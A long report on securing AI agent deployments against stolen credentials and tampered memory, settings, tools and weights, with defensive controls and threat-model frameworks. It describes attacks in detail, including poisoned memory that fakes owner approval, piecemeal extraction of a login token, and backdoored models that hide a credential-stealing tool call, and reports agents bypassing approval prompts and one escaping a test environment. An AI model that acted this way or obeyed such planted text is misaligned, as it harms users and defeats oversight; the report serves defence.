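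Altering memory can be just as powerful, because a false note can make a harmful action look like one the owner has already approved. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, using an OpenClaw agent connected to real Gmail and Stripe payment accounts. Their 12 scenarios involved leaks of private data or actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunds. With clean files, the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation 24.6% of the time. The rate rose to 74.4% when they poisoned its memory, 64.3% when they changed the files describing its identity and rules, and 68.3% when they installed a malicious skill.

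Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant of the four models tested, but false memories still raised the attack success rate against it from 10.0% to 44.2%. Some of the malicious skills contained programs that the computer ran directly, so the model could not refuse to run them. Security researchers experienced with OpenClaw wrote all the attacks by hand, and a less skilled attacker would probably succeed less often.

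### How planted text becomes write access

A prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in an email or web page, has no effect unless the model follows it, and its influence normally ends with the session. An attacker with write access can change the files that the harness loads or enforces in every session. But if an agent can edit its own files, a prompt injection can get it to make the same change for an attacker who has no write access.

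*Zombie Agents* (2026) describes how this happens with memory. After each session, the agent works out its new memory from its old memory and the record of the session:

M_(j+1) = F(M_j, C_j).

Here M_j is the memory before session j, C_j is the record of that session, including any web pages the agent read, and F is the agent's procedure for deciding what to keep. If F keeps an instruction from a hostile page, the instruction becomes part of M_(j+1), and the attacker no longer needs the page.

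The stored text also has to get back into the model's context, as *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) points out. Some files load at the start of every session, but a database entry may do nothing for months, until a customer asks a question that makes the agent retrieve it.

Agents usually accept changes to their memory. In the OpenClaw experiment, the four models accepted between 87.5% and 100% of the malicious memory updates, and between 65.4% and 96.2% of the changes to identity files. Some owners tell their agents to edit themselves. The test agent in *Bad Memory* (2026) has standing orders to update its own instructions as it learns, and to tell its owner afterwards instead of asking first.

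The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated a complete attack on OpenClaw in February 2026. MITRE reports that a malicious web page got the agent to run a script that planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts. The attacker could then keep sending it commands from a remote server.

Restricting self-editing blocks many of these attacks but makes the agent less useful. When Wang, Tu and colleagues told their agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate updates that got through also fell, from 100% to 13.2% or less, depending on the model. The shop has an easier choice than the owner of a personal assistant, because its agent needs to write notes about customers but has no reason to rewrite the refund rules.

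### The tampered Amazon Q release

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant that developers can add to their code editor. In July 2025 a hacker inserted instructions telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources, and Amazon released the altered version as an official update.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the attack to a token with excessive permissions for the product's public code repository. According to a second AWS bulletin (2025), the hacker extracted the token from an automatic build system that ran code submitted by outsiders. The token let the hacker write to the repository, and the next release automatically included the malicious code. AWS replaced the token, withdrew the altered version (1.84.0), and released a clean one.

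The malicious code failed to run because of a syntax error. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the hacker wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and claimed they could have done much more damage. SC Media reports the hacker's claim that the code was defective on purpose.

The OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that nearly a million users were exposed and that safeguards prevented damage. AWS mentions the error but no safeguard that stopped the code, so the users seem to have escaped through the hacker's mistake or restraint. The case shows that one token was enough to get malicious instructions onto customers' machines, but not whether the model would have obeyed them.

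Attackers could exploit a later flaw in Amazon Q without access to Amazon's code. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) explains that a malicious project could contain configuration files with commands that ran automatically once the developer opened the project and agreed to trust it.

### Okta's takeover of an OpenClaw agent

Many people control OpenClaw through a messaging app such as Telegram. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested what an attacker could do after taking over the owner's Telegram account. They work for Okta, a company that sells software for managing logins. Their agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they assumed its owner had given it full access to a computer, including the stored passwords.

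Models usually resist sending secrets over a chat. The testers got around this by splitting the job into steps that looked less risky and resetting the agent partway through, so that it lost its record of the earlier steps. The agent then sent them an image containing a login token.

Access to the Telegram account made the attacker the agent's administrator, able to alter or delete its memory files as well as chat with it. A deployer that lets people configure an agent by message should therefore treat access to the messaging account as write access to the agent.

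Kirk and Daly did not test a lasting change to the agent's memory because the agent was new and had nothing stored. The experiment was a single demonstration with very generous permissions, so it gives no success rate. Kirk says in IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* that an attacker needs to work slowly and patiently to succeed.

### A malicious tool planted in the settings

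Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, measured what happens after an attacker adds a malicious tool to an agent's configuration. The tool was described as summarising the computer's status, but it stole sensitive files. A user then asked for an ordinary status check without mentioning the tool. Han tested three harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, with three Chinese models. Each row of the table covers 180 runs.

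| What the agent's context contained | Agent used the tool | Attacker received data |
|---|---|---|
| The malicious tool | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| The tool and a false memory | 100% | 100% |
| The tool and a warning | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| The tool, the false memory and the warning | 61.7% | 61.1% |
| All of these and a note that the memory was unverified | 4.4% | 1.1% |

According to the false memory, the user had approved the tool and nobody needed to check it. The warning worked because it required the model to inspect the tool's code before using it, and to refuse if it couldn't. In a smaller test, when the warning asked agents to check only the tool's origin, they used the tool in 86.7% of runs.

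The result also depended heavily on the model. With both the false memory and the warning, agents used the tool in 16.7% of runs on GLM-5.3 and 90.0% of runs on DeepSeek's model. No harness blocked the tool in any of the 900 runs, so the only protection was the model not calling it.

The results were less reassuring when the malicious tool was the only way to complete the task. With the warning, the attacker received data in 1.7% of runs, down from 100%, but in 76.1% of runs the agent still exposed sensitive information locally, for example in its reply to the user.

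Han used decoy files on an isolated test system and did not test attackers who adapted to the warning. The experiment also began with the tool already in place, so it does not estimate how often attackers manage to plant one. The experiment is good evidence that agents, at least those using these three models, rarely question a tool that someone has added to their settings.

### Hidden triggers in the weights

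An attacker who changes the weights can alter the agent without changing any settings file. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a word, a date or a customer's name.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored versions of two small Alibaba models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models carried out requests correctly until the date in their context reached a chosen year. After that, they still did the requested work but also made a tool call that sent the user's credentials to an attacker.

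The models made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of the others. In the main test, their replies never mentioned the call. When the researchers put the same call into the original model's context, more than 90% of its replies mentioned it. The backdoored models had learned not to mention the call because the replies in their training examples left it out.

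Ordinary tests missed the backdoor because they did not contain the trigger. Across 18 benchmarks, the larger model's average score was within 0.6 points of the original's. Scores on safety and truthfulness benchmarks did not reliably separate the backdoored models from versions trained only on clean examples. The study covers one trigger and one malicious call in one family of small models, so other backdoors may be easier or harder to find.

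### Edits that change particular answers

Someone can also edit the weights to change a model's answer to one question, with no trigger needed. Developers use such edits to correct outdated facts without retraining the whole model. Editing usually takes far fewer examples than fine-tuning, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). An attacker could use it to make the shop's agent direct customers to a fake website for a delivery company.

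In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted false, biased or harmful content in several models. Editing with ROME, a well-known method, raised the rate at which Meta's Llama 3 gave the planted answer from 22% to 99%. The rates for a Mistral model and an Alibaba model rose to 87% and 99%. All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their general abilities remained largely intact.

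However, the edits were much less precise than these success rates suggest. Llama 3 edited with ROME kept only 42% of the answers that should have stayed the same, a measure called locality. Somebody who asked about facts close to the planted one might well notice a problem, but a general exam contains few such questions, if any.

### Self-hosted and hosted models

If the shop runs its own model, an intruder with write access will usually do better to change the settings than the weights, because the effects are easier to predict. The worms changed settings files and the Amazon Q hacker changed the agent's code, both without needing to change a model's weights.

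Changing weights has required more expertise, but AI is making it easier. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five AI models the weights of three small neural networks and asked them in plain language to add a backdoor to each. Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three. In a language model trained to sort news articles, it changed 0.02% of the weights. The backdoor's trigger then worked every time, and accuracy on normal articles fell only from 94.8% to 94.5%. The news-sorting model had half a billion parameters and a very simple task, so adding a reliable backdoor to a large model that runs an agent is probably much harder.

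The shop might also install an altered model itself. In *SilentCall*, the attacker publishes the model and doesn't need to break into anything. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that people who repackage popular models in compressed form could also add a backdoor, and many users run only those versions.

If the shop rents its model, the developer holds the weights and is usually much better defended, but a successful change there could affect every customer. If the developer trains on users' ratings, an attacker could also change the weights indirectly by submitting ratings. In one experiment in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), poisoning 10% of 2,000 feedback examples raised the rate at which the model gave the planted false answers from 34% to 80.7%. An attacker would find it hard to supply a tenth of the feedback on a popular service.

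Most deployers are much more likely to face altered settings than altered weights. Those that run their own model should still check where the weights came from, while those that rent one have to rely on the developer.

### What would reveal a change

A file hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight, or one word of a system prompt, produces a different hash, so comparing hashes is an easy way to detect tampering. But *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) finds that OpenClaw-type agents store their memory and settings as plain files with no such check. Hashes also work poorly for memory, which is supposed to change. The owner should keep the correct hashes on another machine, since an intruder who can rewrite the files might also rewrite the list of hashes.

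A hash check also misses changes made after the server has loaded the model. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) demonstrated this with a malicious software library that altered a small model in the graphics chip's memory. The model's answers changed while the file on disk, and therefore its hash, stayed the same. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a detector for such tampering, but the weakness is real. A deployer needs to check the software that runs the model as well as the weights.

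Hashes can also identify files already known to be bad. AWS published the hash of the tampered Amazon Q release so customers could recognise it. This method fails against Miasma, which encodes its program differently each time, so no two copies have the same hash.

A cryptographic signature on a release shows that it came from the developer and that nobody has changed it since. A signature would not have exposed the Amazon Q tampering, because the malicious code was already in the product when Amazon released it.

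Comparing files with a known good copy shows what has changed. This works especially well for settings, since a person can read the differences and ask who made them. The copy must date from before the tampering, which is hard to establish if nobody knows when the intruder gained access.

Comparing an agent's weights with the published original is simple if the operator uses an open-weight model unchanged. If the operator has fine-tuned the model, almost every weight may differ for legitimate reasons. Pallakonda and colleagues dealt with this by training a clean model with the same recipe as the suspect one. The backdoored weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original as the clean ones. A platform like Hugging Face might be able to run this check, but few operators could, and a malicious publisher can lie about the recipe.

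Researchers may find easier ways to detect edits to single facts. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that ROME and a related method depend on the same small set of weights whichever fact they change. Interfering with that mechanism during editing cut the edits' success rate from 98% to 38%. A detector could look for signs of the mechanism, but an attacker could switch to another editing method.

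Behavioural tests look for changes in what the agent does. If an edit affects a fraction f of possible questions, a test with n random questions finds it with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If an attacker's alteration affects one question in 100,000, a test with 1,000 questions has about a 1% chance of finding it. Testers can improve their chances by concentrating on answers an attacker would want to change, such as web addresses and payment details.

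To detect backdoors, Pallakonda and colleagues tried making the model's output much more random. At the most extreme setting they report, the backdoored models made the malicious call on 2 to 4% of requests that lacked the trigger, while the clean model never did. At a rate of 2%, 100 requests would have an 87% chance of producing at least one malicious call. However, the researchers already knew which call to look for.

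They had more success checking every tool call just before it ran. A small, fast program screened the calls, and a language model reviewed the most suspicious ones. Together, the program and the model caught every malicious call without access to the weights, though all of these calls were identical. The two checks also wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. If the shop's agent made 2,000 calls a day, an employee would have to handle about 35 false alarms a day.

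## Limiting the damage from stolen or altered settings

No check catches every altered file or malicious tool call, so a deployer also needs controls that still work when an intruder goes unnoticed. A control survives an attack only if the attacker has no access to it. The online shop could enforce its 200-dollar refund limit in any of four places, and each would protect the limit against different attackers.

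| Where the limit is | Dishonest customer (level 0) | Thief with the agent's credentials (level 2) | Intruder who can edit the settings (level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | May fail | Fails | Fails |
| Harness | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Separate service that holds the payment key | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Payment provider | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The last two rows assume that the agent's credentials can't change the limit. If the shop gave its agent an administrator's key, a thief could raise the limit before paying out the money.

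### Five minutes from search to theft

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose AI agents search GitHub for keys that companies have left there by mistake. In one case, an agent found a key that an application used to log in to a company's account on Microsoft's cloud. The agent logged in as the application and, five minutes after starting its search, began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a service for storing keys and passwords. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* adds that the agent's first requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of its interface. The agent corrected this without human help in about 28 seconds.

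Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that this was a single observed case, not an average. Other recent attacks have taken from minutes to days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data*, attackers reached an internet provider's subscriber records seven minutes after their first detected activity. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a case at the security company Barracuda in which an attack that began with an unused cloud key spread to about 10 accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it.

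Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* argues that a security team that answers every alert within five minutes could still be too late. It concludes that the system holding the data should refuse unauthorised requests itself, before anyone investigates. Alerts are still useful against slower attacks like the one on Barracuda.

### The failures NVIDIA's testers kept finding

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (2026) lists four weaknesses that the company's security testers found repeatedly in six months of attacks on agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time.

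The most common weakness was that agents didn't control who could use them. Several held individual employees' credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network. The testers could misuse those credentials through the agent, and could often copy them and use them elsewhere. The other weaknesses were tools that could run any program, unrestricted outgoing connections, and keys that the agent could read in plain text. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents had each weakness.

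Deployers most often tried to prevent attacks with a system prompt that told the model to avoid risky actions, and sometimes added a second model to judge requests or replies. The testers reliably bypassed both, often just by claiming to be administrators. NVIDIA therefore recommends fixed rules that software enforces outside the model.

### A separate service that holds the keys

A secret broker is a service that can use keys on an agent's behalf. At the shop, the agent would ask the broker to refund 35 dollars on a particular order. The broker would check the order and the amount, add the payment key, send the request to the payment provider and return the result. The key would never reach the model or the agent's server, so an attacker who copied the settings (level 1) would no longer get the payment key (level 2) as well.

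Many deployers instead put keys in environment variables, values the operating system passes to a program. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the deployer's own code runs there, but an agent that can run commands can read the variables too. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that needed one token from a settings file. It read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending production passwords to an outside AI service. When the file was missing from a new copy of the project, the assistant read all of the computer's environment variables instead.

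Even with a broker, an intruder who controls the agent can still request refunds that the rules allow. The broker is also an attractive target because it holds all the keys. The theft from Azure Key Vault shows that moving keys into a vault achieves little if a leaked login can open it. A broker that makes the calls itself is safer than one that hands out keys.

### Credentials that expire and fit one task

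The shop can also make a stolen credential less useful. When the agent starts work on a complaint, an identity service could check that the request comes from the shop's server and issue a token that expires after 15 minutes and can read only that customer's orders. A thief who stole a permanent database key instead might be able to read every customer's orders until the shop revoked it.

If a credential has L minutes left before it expires, the owner takes D minutes to notice a theft and R minutes to revoke the credential, the thief can use it for

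min(L, D + R)

minutes. METR's thief used a model key for three weeks, but a 15-minute token would have stopped working long before anyone noticed, unless the thief could get new ones. However, a 15-minute limit would not have stopped a five-minute theft. Against fast attacks, it matters more how little the credential gives access to.

Many keys last for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys, retested keys that had worked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Microsoft recommends managed identities for services that support them, because they let an application log in without storing a key in its code.

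Tying a credential to particular machines also helps. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that attackers used several companies' valid application credentials from a single internet address. A rule accepting those credentials only from the companies' own addresses would probably have blocked the logins.

These measures mainly address level 2. They fail if the intruder controls the agent's server, because requests then come from the right machine and the identity service keeps issuing new tokens. NVIDIA's testers also found refresh tokens, which last longer and are used to get new short-lived tokens. A thief who copies a refresh token can keep renewing their access.

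### Limits and approvals in the receiving system

A payment provider, database or mail service can refuse a request even when the credential is valid. This helps at levels 2 and 3. At the shop, the provider could limit each refund to 200 dollars and each day's total to 1,000 dollars. The fraudster with fifty claims of 190 dollars would then get five refunds on the first day. The sixth would fail, which could alert an employee.

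An attack on a company's Azure account shows that such limits can still work after an attacker steals an application's credentials. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that the attacker took over two applications' identities and used one to make more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts. The main destruction took about seven minutes. Resource locks and deletion protection, which protect only the resources they are applied to, blocked some of the operations, but the attacker still deleted most of the storage accounts it targeted.

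A limit on one connection may not cover another. TechRadar describes an employee whose AI assistant could not reach internal documents through the company's official connection. The assistant confirmed that a new access token would provide another way in, and the token worked. If the document system itself had blocked the request, changing the connection would not have helped.

The developer's service can enforce a spending cap on a model key. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges in some LLMjacking cases passed $100,000 in a single day. But a careful thief can stay below a cap. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool that lets buyers paste in stolen keys and set their own budget limit.

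Human approval is weaker if the request for it passes through the agent. Microsoft's testers saw agents ignore approval prompts, or bypass them because of a false policy planted in their memory. A shop employee should approve large refunds on the payment provider's site, where the provider, rather than the agent, supplies the amount and the recipient.

### Sandboxes and restricted network access

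A sandbox is a closed-off environment that contains only the files and programs an agent needs. A firewall outside it can allow connections only to a short list of services. At the shop, the list would include the model's developer, the mail service, the order database and the secret broker. Together, the sandbox and firewall limit what an attacker can do through the agent, whether the attacker plants text in an email (level 0) or alters the agent's settings (level 3). They don't restrict a thief who has copied a key and is using it from another computer.

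When an agent had strict network limits, NVIDIA's testers had to do everything through the agent. This slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable, because the agent sometimes began to refuse and they had to restart the session. They could still gradually persuade some agents to reveal keys in the chat, which no firewall would have blocked.

A sandbox also fails if it covers only some of the agent's tools. Microsoft (2026) found such a gap in a version of Claude Code that works on GitHub projects. The harness removed secrets from the environment of the tool that ran commands, but the file-reading tool lacked this protection and could reach a model key. Anthropic has since fixed this.

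Attackers can also use connections that the owner allows. After the internet provider's systems blocked direct outgoing connections, the attackers set up a relay inside the network and sent the data out through webhook and notification services, which programs use to send each other automatic messages. Since some route out usually remains, it is safer to keep valuable data out of the sandbox. Microsoft (2026) advises running OpenClaw only in an isolated environment, with dedicated credentials and no sensitive data.

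### Settings the agent cannot edit

To prevent an attacker from using the agent to make lasting changes to its settings (a form of level 3), a deployer can store the settings under a separate account and give the agent read-only access. An employee who wants to change the refund rules submits the new version, a colleague approves it, and a separate program installs it. The agent can still write notes about customers in a separate folder.

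NVIDIA recommends that the operating system block the agent from writing files anywhere another program might run them. An agent without a tool for running commands can still cause harm if it can edit a start-up file that the computer runs later. In some of NVIDIA's tests, attackers could directly manipulate an agent's memory and its instruction file.

This control fails against an intruder who has administrator rights on the server or a key to the system that distributes updates, like the one the Amazon Q hacker used. It also can't fully protect the agent's memory, because the agent has to be able to change it.

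### Access rules learned from normal use

Writing rules by hand for every tool takes a lot of work. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that learns them from a trial period of legitimate use. The system records which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what inputs, then blocks calls that don't fit the pattern. One rule allowed a research agent to read only text files in certain folders, and only between 7:33 am and 8:25 pm.

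The researchers tried it on a research assistant and an IT support agent, using 60 legitimate runs of each to create the rules. They then tested the rules on 80 other legitimate runs and 20 runs with misleading inputs or instructions.

| Type of run | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 20 | Caught 18 (90%) |
| Legitimate | 80 | Wrongly blocked 8 (10%) |
| Legitimate, but the model made a mistake | 6 of the 80 | Flagged all 6 |

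The researchers counted the six mistakes separately because the model itself had gone wrong, for example by inventing a file name. If these are added to the eight wrongly blocked runs, the system could have interrupted 14 of the 80 legitimate requests, or 17.5%. Four of those eight runs had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other four followed legitimate sequences that had not come up in the trial period.

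With only 20 misleading runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The researchers also did not test an attacker who had studied the rules. The length of the trial period also matters, since rules based on only ten runs accepted almost any text.

AgentGuardian runs inside the agent's own software, so it mainly addresses level 0. An intruder who can edit the harness could remove it, and a thief who uses a stolen key directly would bypass it. A deployer could avoid this weakness by having the secret broker enforce similar rules.

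### Agents that nobody uses

An unused agent may still hold working keys, and nobody is likely to notice if it behaves oddly. In October 2026, the company Arrakis Security published figures on thousands of agents it had examined over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending a request that the agent could not verify. Of all the agents, 19% had keys or tokens that never expired in their configurations.

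The figures come from Arrakis's customers, who may differ from other companies, and Arrakis has a commercial interest in the problem. Some of the agents run only once a quarter, so the 180-day figure is a better estimate of how many are abandoned. Even so, the results suggest that many companies could remove a lot of access without losing anything useful.

A deployer can list its agents with their owners and the dates they last ran, switch off any that nobody claims, and revoke their keys. This protects against thieves who would use an agent's keys (level 2) and outsiders who could start the agent (level 0). It fails if the deployer deletes the agent but leaves its keys active.

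### Decoy keys and unusual behaviour

A decoy key looks like a real credential but gives access to nothing, and any attempt to use it triggers an alert. If the shop puts one in its configuration file, it may learn that someone has copied the settings (level 1), which would otherwise leave little trace. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* reports that Microsoft found decoys effective against ARTEX, with less attack traffic and precise detection.

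AI agents seem especially likely to find decoy credentials. GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a test project and had an ARTEX agent examine it. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them. It started searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when nobody had asked it to look for credentials. The model refused to use the keys it found, but agents in the ARTEX campaign that Amazon observed routinely tested the keys they found.

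Suppose the shop's file contains four real keys and four decoys. A thief who tries them in random order has a 50% chance of starting with a decoy and a 93% chance of trying at least one in the first three attempts. The alert still comes after the theft, so it should automatically revoke the real keys. A thief who recognises and avoids the decoys, or uses only the payment key, will not set off the alert.

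Comparing what an agent does with what it usually does, as Darktrace advises, can reveal that an attacker is using real keys (level 2) or has altered the agent (level 3). At the shop, the signs might be unusual numbers of orders read or refunds requested. The logs need to be stored where nobody can use the agent's credentials to change them.

ARTEX's bursts of requests and rapid retries are easy to see in logs. *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that such tools "trade stealth for speed". The agency warns that later ones may be quieter. A thief who makes a few ordinary-looking requests a day is already hard to tell from the real agent.

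### The order of response after a theft

The first step is to revoke every credential the agent could reach. Disconnecting the server would not stop a thief using a copied key elsewhere. Removing the key from public code doesn't help either, because older versions of the code still contain it. In GitGuardian's test, the agent recovered a key that the project's next update had deleted.

Revoking only the key known to be stolen may not be enough. According to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), attackers collected more credentials in 52.2% of intrusions that began with valid accounts. Microsoft seems to have missed some keys in 2026. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that attackers stole credentials from the company in May, that it apparently never replaced them, and that the same attackers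 later seem to have used them against 73 of its code repositories. A deployer that already has a list of which programs depend on each key can act faster because it knows what revoking the key will interrupt.

The next step is to disconnect the agent from the network and its tools while keeping its files and logs as evidence. A researcher's AI agent escaped a test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a software company. WorkOS responded by blocking internet access to all its internally developed tools and replacing the credentials of connected services. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), WorkOS acknowledged it had been slow to detect the breach.

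The deployer can then restore the agent on a clean machine from a copy made before the attack, checking the copy's hashes and signatures. The latest official version isn't always safe. The Hacker News reports that on 17 November 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's package for building agents. Restoring the agent's memory from an older copy also loses legitimate notes made since then, which an employee may have to review and add back.

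Before reconnecting the agent, the deployer needs to review what the attacker did with the agent's access. At the shop, this would include refunds, emails, changes to customer records and any new accounts or keys. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes intruders who created new keys valid until 2028. In one company's account, an application they controlled gave itself the highest administrator role. If the company had revoked only the original stolen key, the intruders would still have had these other ways in.

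The last step is to issue replacement credentials to the restored agent, preferably with fewer permissions and shorter lifetimes. This step comes last because any credentials issued before the restoration would go to the altered agent.

If a thief steals an agent's weights, the developer can close the thief's route in and replace any weights the thief altered on its servers, but it can't recall the stolen copy. Similarly, a shop that uses an AI agent can't recall copied customer records, so it has to restrict in advance which orders the agent can read.

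## Building a threat model for an agent deployment

Few deployers can put every control in place at once. A threat model helps them choose among them by connecting each control to the attackers it would stop and the harm it would prevent. The following procedure uses the five levels of access: the interface only (0), copied settings (1), working credentials (2), write access (3) and copied weights (4).

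1. List the agent's parts, including every key, and write down who holds each one.
2. Name the people who might plausibly attack it.
3. Give each attacker an access level, or several if one would lead to another.
4. Trace what that access permits, both through the agent and without it.
5. Estimate the harm to the deployer and to everyone else.
6. Mark the existing controls that would still work against that attacker.
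7. Choose changes, starting where the harm is large and few controls survive.
8. Test the assumptions behind those choices.
9. Repeat the exercise when the tools, the model or the people with access change.

A deployer that lists only strangers as attackers will miss some serious ones. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also lists compromised tools, other agents and insiders with elevated authority. Even an insider with little authority can be dangerous. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an office agent that holds broad company credentials. An employee, or anyone who takes over the employee's account, can ask it for documents the employee isn't allowed to open.

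*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) also includes failures with no attacker, such as a model's mistake. This is sensible because a daily cap on refunds limits losses from mistakes as well as theft.

### What the main frameworks offer

A deployer can use an existing framework, such as STRIDE, to find threats it would otherwise overlook. Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in 1999 for software in general. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, and a deployer considers each one for every part of its system. When considering repudiation, the online shop would see that it might struggle to prove it hadn't made the refunds a thief issued with its payment key.

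MAESTRO, a 2025 framework designed for AI agents, divides a system into seven layers, from the model and its data to the wider network of agents around it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, applied MAESTRO to OpenClaw and rated the exposure of model keys in configuration files as a critical threat. One defence it describes is a check that rejects files readable by every user of the computer. The check would do little against an infostealer running under the owner's account.

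MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogues attack techniques under 16 tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025), compiled with input from more than 100 people, highlights hijacked behaviour, misused tools, and abused identities and privileges. OWASP maintains a separate list for applications built on language models.

| Framework | What it contributes | What it omits |
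|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Six kinds of threat to consider for every part | Anything specific to AI, such as instructions hidden in data |
| MAESTRO | A search through every layer of an agent system | A division of attackers by what they can read, use or change |
| MITRE ATLAS | Detailed techniques, real cases and ratings of the evidence | The likelihood and cost of an attack on a particular deployer |
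| OWASP lists | A short set of common risks, with advice | Risks that are rare in general but serious for one deployer |

ATLAS is the most useful of these for theft and tampering, because three of its techniques closely match levels 1 to 3. They cover discovering an agent's configuration, taking credentials from it and modifying it. MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* notes that an attacker may find the settings in files and dashboards, or ask the agent which tools it has.

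ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. These ratings don't show how common an attack is, and they can go out of date quickly. In February 2026, MITRE rated modifying an agent's settings as only "demonstrated", but that same month the SANDWORM_MODE worm began altering such settings in real attacks.

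ATLAS has also offered little on defences against this technique. In February, MITRE listed them as still under investigation, and D3FEND, its separate catalogue of defences, has no entries linked to the technique. Deployers therefore have to look elsewhere for controls.

The ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. Zenity, a security company, worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent techniques in 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project has helped add more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases.

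### How OpenClaw uses ATLAS

OpenClaw's draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* is a good example of a framework applied to a real agent. It marks five boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, from the messaging apps to the marketplace for skills. It rates 13 threats by likelihood and impact and describes how attacks combine. In one chain, an attacker publishes a malicious skill, gets it past the marketplace's checks and uses it to collect credentials.

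The draft gives much less attention to altered settings. It recommends checking the configuration's integrity, but only as a medium-term task, and none of the 13 ratings covers the threat that this check addresses.

OpenClaw's security policy treats anyone who can modify its settings as a trusted operator, so reports of flaws that can be exploited only with that access are out of scope. This is a reasonable way for developers to sort bug reports, because a person who can rewrite the settings already controls the agent. But a company that runs OpenClaw still has to consider who could get that access.

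An attacker might change an agent's configuration through the agent itself. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a tool that let the model change some of the program's settings. A hand-written list protected the sensitive ones, but the developers added settings faster than they updated the list. Someone who planted instructions in the agent's input could therefore have made lasting changes to how it ran commands or forwarded credentials. A list of the few settings the model may change would have been safer, because any new setting would have started out protected.

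### Attackers that published threat models exclude

Like SafeHarness and SAFE-Mem, four other papers assume that an attacker can't tamper with the agent itself. In *AgentVisor* (2026), the attacker can't modify the agent, its system prompt or its tools. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) excludes changes to the weights or harness, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) excludes changes to the code, configuration or environment. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) lets the attacker influence documents and tool results but not the system prompt or the weights.

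These limits make sense for a study of prompt injection, since researchers can test a defence properly only if they know what the attacker can do. But someone attacking the actual product may be able to do more. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) treats the operating system as trusted, yet people run OpenClaw on their own machines, and an infostealer has already copied one user's files.

Planted text can also give an attacker write access. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), for example, the attacker uses a document to make the agent store a false memory. *Bad Memory* notes that trusting memory files is reasonable while users and their own agents write them. It stops being reasonable when people paste in instruction files from an online forum, now a common way to share agent setups.

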